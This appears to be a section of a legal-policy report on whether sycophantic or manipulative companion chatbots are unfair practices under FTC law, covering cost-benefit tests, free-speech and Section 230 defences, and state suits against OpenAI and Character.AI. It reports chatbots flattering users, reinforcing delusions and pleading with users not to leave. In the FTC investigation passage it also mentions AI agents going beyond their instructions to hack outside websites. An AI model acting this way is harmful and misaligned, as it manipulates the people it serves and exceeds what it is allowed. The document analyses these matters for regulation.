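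Companies also fear that experimentation will stop if the FTC can punish every design that goes wrong. Wright objected to the Apple settlement partly because it seemed to require a company to fix all its flaws in advance. Ohlhausen replied that Apple's offense was failing to address a problem after it became clear, and the majority noted that customers had complained for years. Ohlhausen's reasoning would protect a chatbot company that tries a new personality, finds that it flatters people and withdraws it. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy office, lists safety and legal compliance along with innovation among the benefits that would have to be weighed in an unfairness case against AI. Safety and legal compliance are strong reasons for a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but not to flatter users.

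### Do honest rivals lose customers?

Section 45(n) also counts benefits to competition. A company might say that an agreeable chatbot is a better product, and that rivals are free to offer a blunter one. This argument would be persuasive if customers could easily judge what they were getting. Sayyed notes that many AI services are cheap, in constant use and easy to compare through public tests, which gives companies a reason to be honest. But he adds that customers will find some outputs harder to evaluate, and one-sided advice is an obvious example.

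This could put an honest company at a disadvantage. The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether people prefer an agreeable chatbot, and all of them were short. No one has yet shown that flattery wins customers from honest rivals over months of real use.

The competitive benefit of farewell tactics looks even weaker. De Freitas and colleagues describe companion apps as having long sessions but losing many customers in the long run. A message that keeps someone talking for another minute doesn't force rivals to build a better product, and they can copy it quickly.

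An order against one company could still leave its users worse off if they moved to an app with more aggressive tactics, and the company would have lost them by obeying the law. The FTC could reduce this risk by acting against several companies at once. It would also have to consider whether users would move, which is doubtful if the only change they noticed was that the chatbot said goodbye more politely.

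### A worked balance for farewell tactics

The hypothetical companion app from the earlier example of how small losses add up has 2 million users. Suppose it answers every goodbye with a message designed to keep the user talking, and the FTC compares it with an otherwise identical app that answers with a polite farewell. All the figures below are invented and cover one year.

| Effect of the message | Calculation | Value |
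|---|---|---|
| **Injury** | | |
| Unwanted purchases | 5% of users spend $12 on messages of no value to them | $1,200,000 |
| Lost sleep that leads to medical bills or missed work | 0.1% of users lose $500 | $1,000,000 |
| *Total injury* | | *$2,200,000* |
| **Benefit** | | |
| Enjoyable extra conversation | 10% of users are glad they stayed and value it at $3 | $600,000 |
| Subsidy to free users | Advertising revenue that the company passes on | $200,000 |
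| Cost of changing the message | Saved by leaving it alone | $100,000 |
| *Total benefit* | | *$900,000* |

The injury exceeds the benefit by $1.3 million, so the message fails this part of the test. If the share of users who are glad they stayed were a third instead of a tenth, and nothing else changed, their enjoyment would be worth $2 million. The total benefit would rise to $2.3 million, and the message would pass. The message passes once the share reaches about 32 percent.

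The farewell experiments suggest that the more realistic figure depends on the message. In the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read, every user who kept talking after "I want to say one more thing" showed curiosity, and 4.1 percent reacted negatively. After the chatbot begged them not to leave, 2.1 percent showed curiosity and 20.8 percent objected. A company would struggle to claim that a third of its users enjoy being begged to stay. It could plausibly claim that a third are glad to hear one more thing, although that message did not raise users' ratings of how enjoyable it would be to continue.

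The choice of baseline affects the result more than any number in the table. If the company could count everything users get from the app, and each user valued that at $60 a year, the benefit would be $120 million, and the message would still pass even if the injury were fifty times larger.

Weighing the benefits against users' losses matters only if users could not reasonably have avoided them, so it is most useful in cases about minors or companies that make leaving difficult.

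### Why the same sum is harder for flattery

The FTC can compare a manipulative goodbye with a polite one, but flattery has no such clear alternative because it comes in degrees and runs through the whole conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found benefits from an ordinary chatbot but did not compare it with a less flattering one. The flattery may have reduced those benefits or made people more willing to listen.

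The same sentence can also help one user and harm another. "You should trust your instincts" might encourage one person to finish a novel and another to stop taking medication. Much of the harm happens outside the product, in a quarrel or a bad investment, so the company has no record of it.

Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the result. If a chatbot has 800 million users who each get 10 cents' worth of pleasure a year from being flattered, the benefit is $80 million. If flattery leads one user in 100,000 to make a mistake that costs $10,000, the injury is also $80 million. No study has measured the true rate. If it is one in a million, the injury is $8 million, but if it is one in 10,000, the injury is $800 million.

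The Senate report on the 1994 amendments, quoted by Ohlhausen, says that a numerical comparison of benefits and harms may be unnecessary in many cases and impossible in others. The FTC must still gather and consider reasonably available evidence, and for flattery in general that evidence does not yet show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

A narrower charge of unfairness is easier to weigh. If a chatbot gives the correct dose of a drug and then accepts a dangerous one because the user insists, the user gains nothing of value. The alternative is also clear, since the chatbot could have kept to its first answer. The remaining drawbacks are the expense of testing and some loss of warmth, both of which a company can measure before it releases the model.

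## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

The three-part unfairness test comes from an act of Congress, so a company whose chatbot design meets all three parts can still win if the Constitution or another statute protects its conduct. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a chatbot produces little except words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to some orders a regulator might want, while Section 230 is probably a much smaller one.

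### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on chatbot output arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether to dismiss the suit before hearing any evidence, so she had to assume the complaint's allegations were true.

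The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's motion cited many cases in which courts had rejected claims that speech led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The heading above that passage adds "at this stage", and she left open whether chatbot output is protected.

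Her first reason was that the company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but had not explained how they were alike. She also relied on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a large language model.

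Conway also let the claim under Florida's consumer-protection law proceed, because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them. Those allegations concern deception, and the order does not apply the three-part test for unfairness, so it is not authority on whether flattery or cultivated dependence is unfair.

Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request, as did *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group. But the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports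 that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

Another federal court in Florida may rule on the same defense. A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow was still arguing that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Because the case concerns help with a shooting, a ruling might have little bearing on claims about flattery.

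### Whose speech is it?

The chatbot itself has no rights to assert, as Conway pointed out in a footnote citing a 1983 case about Blackie, a talking cat. The judges in that case held that Blackie was not a person under the Bill of Rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Garcia's lawyers used the case to argue that words without a human speaker are not speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued similarly in a supporting brief that a language model generates text statistically and has no intent to express anything.

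The company is a more plausible speaker. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, notes that AI firms select the training data, set goals for the model's behavior and build its filters, and compares this to editors' control over a newspaper. The comparison works well for a companion that a company deliberately made affectionate, but less well for flattery the company did not want. OpenAI, for example, called its flattering GPT-4o update a mistake, and after that it could hardly have defended the flattery as an editorial message.

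The users' right to receive information avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on who wrote the words. In 1965, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor and sharp critic of the ruling, thinks Character Technologies gave up some of its best arguments by relying on its users' rights and saying so little about its own. Goldman was also uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive information when the listener was allegedly addicted to it.

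Even so, courts will probably treat most chatbot text as speech, because the alternative would give the government too much power. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. A regulator who argued that chatbot output is not speech would be relying on one trial judge's refusal to decide. Regulators would be safer assuming that the output is speech and asking which restrictions the First Amendment still allows.

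### How strictly would a court review a ban on flattery?

Whether a free speech defence succeeds depends on what the restriction targets. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass this test. If a rule has nothing to do with content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts also give less protection to speech that proposes a sale, and none to misleading advertising.

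A general ban on flattery would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. If a chatbot calls a user's poem brilliant, the FTC would have to judge how good the poem is to decide whether that is flattery. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) raise the same objection to the FTC's proposed policy on accuracy in AI, which they say "cannot be applied without examining what a system said".

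The evidence would also have to be stronger than the three-part test requires. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had cited studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said the studies mostly showed correlation and any effects were small. The surveys linking AI use to loneliness in teenagers also show only correlation, and the randomized experiments on flattery tested only adults and mostly measured opinions and intentions.

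### Why Section 230 fits a chatbot poorly

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A forum is therefore liable for a libel it writes itself but not for one a user posts. A companion chatbot's plea for a user to stay is more like the forum's own writing, because the company's model generates it.

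The FTC has defeated the platform immunity defence in an unfairness case. Accusearch, which sold people's telephone records, argued that outside researchers had supplied them. The appeals court held that Accusearch was partly responsible for developing the content because it had paid the researchers to obtain confidential records. A company that trained a chatbot's model and wrote its instructions has played a larger part in developing the chatbot's responses than Accusearch did in developing the records it sold.

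Section 230 still protects a company that only passes on what others wrote. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Meta over fraudulent investment advertisements because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create them. A Munich court made a similar distinction under German law. According to a story in Techdirt's *liability* archive, it held Google responsible for false claims in its AI search summaries, which it classified as Google's own content and not as a list of search results.

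A chatbot company could still claim platform immunity where its chatbot quotes a web page or where a user wrote the character. But Garcia's complaint alleged that custom characters on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is right, the company is the source of any threats a jealous character makes, even if a user wrote the character's description.

The two defenses also conflict. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own protected speech will struggle to argue in the same case that somebody else provided them. Relying on users' free speech rights instead eases the conflict, because the company does not have to say who the speaker is.

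### Design and content in the Meta cases

Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 immunity than chatbot companies because their users write most of what appears on the screen. Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the states suing Meta therefore focus on design. Their 2023 lawsuit accuses Meta of building features into Instagram and Facebook that drive excessive use by children, and of lying about the risks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 narrowed the claims but did not bar them entirely, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal*.

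In June 2026 the district court denied Meta's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) presents this as one of a series of victories. The ruling was important, but it established only that the claims need a trial, not that any design was unfair.

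Meta had meanwhile appealed the earlier ruling on Section 230. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (Nguyen, 2026, text on FindLaw). A company with immunity from suit could have appealed immediately, because a trial would destroy that protection. Meta has to wait until the district court case is over before it can appeal.

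*The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the judges therefore did not decide whether Section 230 covers product design. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) also notes that they avoided the merits. The judges did not rule on unfairness either.

EFF fears the decision will hurt companies much smaller than Meta. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will take down users' posts to avoid them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complains that courts have been weakening the law for years. These worries are reasonable for forums and review sites. A company that writes its own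 chatbot's replies has less to lose, although in the western states it too would normally have to wait until a case ends to appeal a ruling against it on Section 230.

After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta in a social media addiction case, the company argued that the plaintiff was addicted to content posted by third parties and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A company that runs a companion chatbot cannot blame third-party content in this way.

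### When the design consists of words

The distinction between design and content, which helped the states against Meta, is harder to apply to a chatbot. A court can describe an endless feed or a missing age check without reading any posts, but it has to read a chatbot's goodbye message to decide whether the message is manipulative.

*Garcia* shows the difficulty of separating design from expression. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, but also the programming of characters to use human mannerisms such as saying "Uhm", which concerns what the characters say.

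Goldman calls the line between design and expression "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also quotes an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, which rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court thought "addictive" was just another way of calling the platform engaging. It also thought that speech needs the most protection when it has the most effect.

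Part of Goldman's argument is out of date. He wrote in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks. A month after *Garcia*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their users' ages. That decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it does not settle whether states can require age checks for companion chatbots.

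Goldman is right about flattery, which exists only in what the chatbot says. But a company makes many other choices that a regulator can describe without judging any message. It decides how many notifications to send to someone who has stopped opening the app, whether the exit button is easy to find, whether free messages run out in the middle of an argument, and which measurements determine whether a new version goes on sale. The distinction between design and speech still holds for these choices, and a complaint that began with them would be easier to defend than one that began with a transcript.

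### The critics' case and the reply

Barthold makes the broadest argument against regulating chatbot output. The Supreme Court has protected flag burning, videos of animal cruelty and hateful signs at funerals, and it protects speech precisely because speech is powerful. Calling a chatbot a product doesn't remove that protection, because books and films are products too. Barthold says the state may not treat citizens as "too fragile, too gullible, or too impressionable to encounter disfavored ideas". On this view, an adult who wants an agreeable companion is entitled to one. Barthold also argues that anyone who supports controls should imagine their political enemies in charge of those controls.

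Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that a model becomes useful only after its developer has chosen what kinds of answers to reward, so there is no neutral version that a regulator could order the developer to restore. They regard those choices as protected expression, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. Techdirt likewise writes, "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." It adds that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required the agency to evaluate the news itself.

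Free speech arguments are more persuasive against rules about which opinions a chatbot may support than against rules about pressuring users. A rule against companion chatbots begging users not to log off would apply whatever they had been discussing, so it would not target ideas the government dislikes. Consumer law has long covered some conduct that consists of words, including fraud, threats and harassing calls from debt collectors.

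The rights of listeners can also support the regulator. Barthold cites *Martin v. Struthers*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on delivering leaflets door to door. The Court wanted each householder to decide whether to receive or refuse the caller. In 1970, in *Rowan v. Post Office*, it upheld a law that let people order a company to stop mailing them advertisements they found sexually offensive. Someone who has said goodbye to a companion chatbot, or turned down its invitation to return, has made a similar decision. The comparison is strongest for unwanted notifications, which reach people outside the app, and weaker for a single message inside an app that the user can close.

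The critics Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the FTC may police billing and marketing, and may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injuries. Such statements could include a companion chatbot falsely telling a paying user that a human is waiting for a reply. Goldman would probably disagree, since he treats a character's claim that it is real as part of the fiction.

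### Three possible orders

The table compares three orders a regulator might seek. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last column is a prediction.

| Order | What an inspector would examine | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pressure users to stay after they say goodbye | Replies to test farewells | Strict, unless a court sees the message as sales pressure |
| Do not tune the model to increase time spent or messages sent | Training goals and release decisions | Intermediate, if a court sees the rule as neutral about content |
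| Disagree with users who are wrong | Whether each answer is correct | Strict |

The first order is narrow, which would help it under any level of scrutiny. It would be easiest to defend where the chatbot asks the user to pay for more messages, because the plea then proposes a sale. A plea in a free app is harder to classify as commercial, although the company may earn advertising revenue from the extra time. The regulator could reduce this problem by ordering the app to send nothing after a goodbye until the user writes again. That rule would apply whatever the chatbot says, but it would also forbid a harmless "good night". For adults, the order is also weak on grounds unrelated to the First Amendment, because most of them can simply leave.

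An order against tuning a chatbot for engagement would not restrict what it says, so an inspector would not have to judge its replies. Barrett's opinion in *Moody* helps the regulator by suggesting that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". The majority said it was not considering feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. Companies would answer that the choice of goal is itself editorial, and that newspapers also test headlines to see which attract readers. A judge would want to know why the rule should apply to chatbots and not to newspapers. The regulator's best answer would be evidence that tuning for engagement injures chatbot users. The order might also fail to reduce flattery, which can come from raters' preferences or example answers even when nobody measures engagement.

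A duty to disagree is the weakest of the three. It would force companies to speak and require the government to decide which users are wrong. In *Moody*, the majority wrote that the government has no business deciding "the right balance of private expression". Courts would strike down a duty to challenge users' views on immigration or abortion.

A narrower order, such as one forbidding a chatbot to abandon a correct drug dose because the user insists, has a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. It would still regulate speech based on content, but protecting people from poisoning is a compelling interest, and the order would not restrict opinions. The outcome is still uncertain. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its guide to wild mushrooms and became seriously ill, reasoning that a publisher has no duty to investigate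 the accuracy of its books. A regulator could reply that the chatbot company had tested its own model and knew how often it gave in to users, whereas the publisher had not written the guide.

Disclosure requirements are easier to defend than any of these orders. Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think this could cover a model's training sources or the instructions the company gives it, but not an admission that the company puts some ideology ahead of accuracy. They also doubt that benchmarks are reliable enough yet for mandatory disclosure. That would be a problem for a required sycophancy score, because results vary so much from test to test. The government could probably require a company to reveal that it trains its chatbot on users'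 approval ratings. But Ibrahim and colleagues' tests of warnings suggest that disclosure alone would do little against flattery.

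## What enforcers and legislatures have done so far

No court has yet decided whether a sycophantic or emotionally manipulative chatbot is unfair under the three-part test in section 5. The FTC has opened inquiries, while the states have filed most of the government lawsuits, often under laws with looser standards than section 5. Several legislatures have written rules that apply without proof of injury.

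### The FTC since January 2025

In January 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Department of Justice. The agency said My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, posed risks to young users, but it did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not tell which practice it objected to. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that the complaint misapplied section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became the agency's chairman a few days later, and no public federal lawsuit over My AI followed.

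In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce product reviews. The order had barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. One of the complaint's two charges was unfairness, on the theory that the tool could fill the market with fake reviews. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of section 5 and that the order burdened innovation. Mufarrige objected to condemning a technology merely because someone might misuse it.

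The reversal shows the risk of relying on the words "likely to cause" without evidence of harm. It is less damaging to a case about farewell tactics, because a companion chatbot makes its plea directly to the person it may hurt, whereas Rytr's reviews could mislead shoppers only after someone else posted them.

In its 2025 orders, the FTC requested information from chatbot companies without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Its proposed policy statement of July 2026, which Techdirt criticized, concerns undisclosed ideological steering and does not address flattery.

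On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a source who described it as a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says that ABC reported allegations of "unfair or deceptive acts", but that neither network specified the conduct being investigated.

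The timing of the FTC's investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that flattery is not its main subject. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the investigation in the context of AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. By October 15 the FTC had sent subpoenas to both companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) also connect the subpoenas to safety incidents. The agency could still ask about engagement or dependence, since a consumer-protection investigation can change direction as documents arrive.

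Advocacy groups wrote a 67-page complaint about the companion app Replika and sent it to the FTC, which does not have to act on it. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts the complaint among the industry's recent legal troubles. An FTC case begins only if the commissioners vote to issue a complaint themselves, so headlines about an "FTC complaint" against a companion app can mislead.

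### The older test that some states keep

Section 45(n) limits the FTC but not the states. Many states copied the words "unfair or deceptive" from federal law while the FTC was still using the three factors from its 1964 cigarette rule, and some state courts kept those factors after Congress replaced them. Courts in Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Montana and North Carolina have asked whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers.

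A state doesn't necessarily have to prove all three factors. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a practice can be unfair if it strongly meets one factor or meets all three to a lesser degree. Other states use different wording. Iowa's statute, which is close to the federal test, defines an unfair practice as one that causes substantial, unavoidable injury that its benefits do not outweigh. Kansas and Arkansas prohibit deceptive and "unconscionable" practices, a word that courts usually apply to grossly one-sided dealings in which the weaker party had no real choice.

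The difference between the two tests could decide a case about farewell tactics. Under the federal test, a company can defeat the charge by showing that adults could easily have left. A state using the older test could argue that programming a companion to say it will suffer when a lonely customer logs off is unethical, even if the customer could have closed the app.

But the company's argument is still relevant. In *Robinson*, the court rejected a claim that a car lease's terms were oppressive, partly because customers could have leased elsewhere. A judge in such a state would probably still consider how hard it was to leave the chatbot, though that factor would no longer settle the matter by itself.

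The older test is also vague. The word "unethical" gives a company little guidance about how affectionate its chatbot may be, and two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same message.

### The letter of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Character Technologies, Replika and other AI businesses. Their letter is the clearest official statement so far that flattery itself may break consumer law (Attorneys General, 2025). They wrote that "Sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns", which impair people's autonomy, and warned that companies may be liable for using them.

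As evidence of harm, the letter lists deaths, a murder-suicide, hospital admissions for psychosis, domestic violence and poisonings. It also describes chatbots that claimed to feel abandoned when talking with children, or told children to keep secrets from their parents. Much of this comes from press reports and from an advocacy group's tests of accounts registered to children, so it shows what worried the states but does not establish what caused each injury.

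The letter defines its terms very broadly. A "delusional" output is any that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. By that definition, an ordinary factual mistake is delusional. The letter cites DarkBench for calling sycophancy a dark pattern, but DarkBench is a research benchmark, not a statute or court decision. Even if sycophancy is a dark pattern, a state whose law resembles the federal test would have to prove an injury that users could not reasonably avoid.

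The letter contains sixteen demands, with a deadline of January 16, 2026 for companies to commit to them. Companies were to:

- test for harmful sycophantic outputs before releasing a model, and recall a product if they could not stop them;
- train the people who rate answers about sycophancy;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type;
- separate decisions about model safety from "revenue optimization";
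- tell users directly if a chatbot had exposed them to potentially harmful flattery;
- let outside auditors examine their models.

The demand for a permanent warning is among the weakest, because such warnings achieved little in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Testing before release is more promising, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. A requirement to separate safety from revenue would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a rule about what the chatbot says.

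### What Florida pleads against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) filed the complaint in a state court on June 1 and also named Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as a defendant. The complaint covers the design of ChatGPT as well as mass shootings, suicide, children's privacy and Altman's business history. It charges unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices separately.

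Florida's unfairness count uses both tests. The state quotes a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision that keeps the older language about immoral and unscrupulous conduct. It also alleges that the injuries are substantial, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided them, and that no benefits outweigh them, citing a 2014 state appeals court decision. If a judge chose the stricter test, Florida could keep its complaint as written but would have to prove much more.

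Florida's factual allegations about flattery take up only a few pages. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and prolong conversations in order to gather training data and sell subscriptions. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" is often the right answer.

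The complaint's account of Allan Brooks is more persuasive. Brooks, who had not finished high school, came to believe over several weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked ChatGPT whether it was only role-playing, and it assured him the work was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. According to the complaint, it also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately.

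That purchase is the kind of injury the law most readily counts, and the repeated reassurance makes it harder to say that Brooks should have protected himself. But Brooks lives in Canada, and Eugene Torres, an accountant and the complaint's other detailed example of someone flattered by a chatbot, lived in New York, so Florida will need evidence about people in Florida. The complaint also cites research on declining mental effort among people who use AI to write essays, but that research concerns relying on a tool for work and has little to do with a chatbot's affection or praise.

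The unfairness count lists ten practices. Two of them are offering features that "promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and falsely representing that ChatGPT has human emotions in order to win users' trust and keep them engaged. The others concern warnings, age checks, parental consent, dangerous information, safety testing, self-harm and reliability. The list does not mention sycophancy. Three of the ten, including the one about emotions, depend on a false representation, so they would fit equally well under the deception count.

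Florida's complaint makes two parts of the federal test harder to meet than they need to be. It weighs the harms against "any benefits of ChatGPT use", so OpenAI can argue that everything people get from the product counts, not just the benefits of the features that prolong use. On avoidability, Florida says users could not protect themselves because OpenAI made no effort to tell the public about the dangers, but the complaint cites OpenAI's public explanation of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Florida could more plausibly argue that few users read that explanation or could act on it.

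Florida has also changed its explanation of why chatbots flatter users. Its attorney general signed the December letter, which said that giving user ratings too much influence can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Six months later, the state alleged that OpenAI designed the flattery to manipulate people. Neither of Florida's unfairness tests strictly requires intent, so the state could prove its case without this allegation, and OpenAI's post-mortems would help the state more if it took that approach.

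If Florida wins, the penalties could be expensive for OpenAI. State law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The FTC, by contrast, usually cannot fine a company for the first use of a new unfair practice.

The only significant ruling so far in Florida's suit against OpenAI concerns which court should hear it. In September 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that a state consumer-protection claim based on a violation of federal law did not give the federal court jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Dickerson (2026) also reports the decision in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge did not consider whether ChatGPT's design is unfair.

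On September 28, Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation. Neither measure targets flattery. Barring minors from ChatGPT would protect them from it but leave adults like Brooks with the same chatbot.

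### Eight more states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. At least four of them had signed the December letter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

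The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that this trust was then abused when the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. This theory, in which agreeableness is the first step toward an injury, fits the three-part test better than a complaint about flattery alone, because a bad medical decision or a death is clearly a substantial injury. But the states would then have to prove that the user relied on the chatbot because it was agreeable, and a person who asks for help with an attack may simply want the information.

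The suits also make many claims unrelated to flattery. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of releasing rogue AI agents, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, an allegation closer to companion design. If Arizona can show that this happens regularly, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that parents should have stepped in.

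The states emphasize deception when describing their cases. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and Iowa's attorney general said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans". This focus is sensible because the states can compare OpenAI's safety claims with its test results without first showing that flattery injured anyone.

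OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the teen version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in August. The states reply that the new version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. Later improvements would matter more to any court orders than to liability for earlier conduct. The states want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

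If an Iowa court rules on unfairness, the state's statute will require it to decide whether the injuries were avoidable and whether benefits outweigh them, much as a federal court would. The ruling would therefore be more informative for the FTC than a victory in Montana under the older test.

### Snap and Character.AI

Utah had already taken up the subject of the FTC's stalled referral by suing Snap in June 2025. Its complaint covers My AI along with other Snapchat features that the state considers addictive. Covering them together may help Utah show a pattern of designing for engagement, but it could also make it hard to determine how much harm the chatbot caused. For example, a teenager who loses sleep to Snapchat may be keeping up a streak with friends and hardly using My AI.

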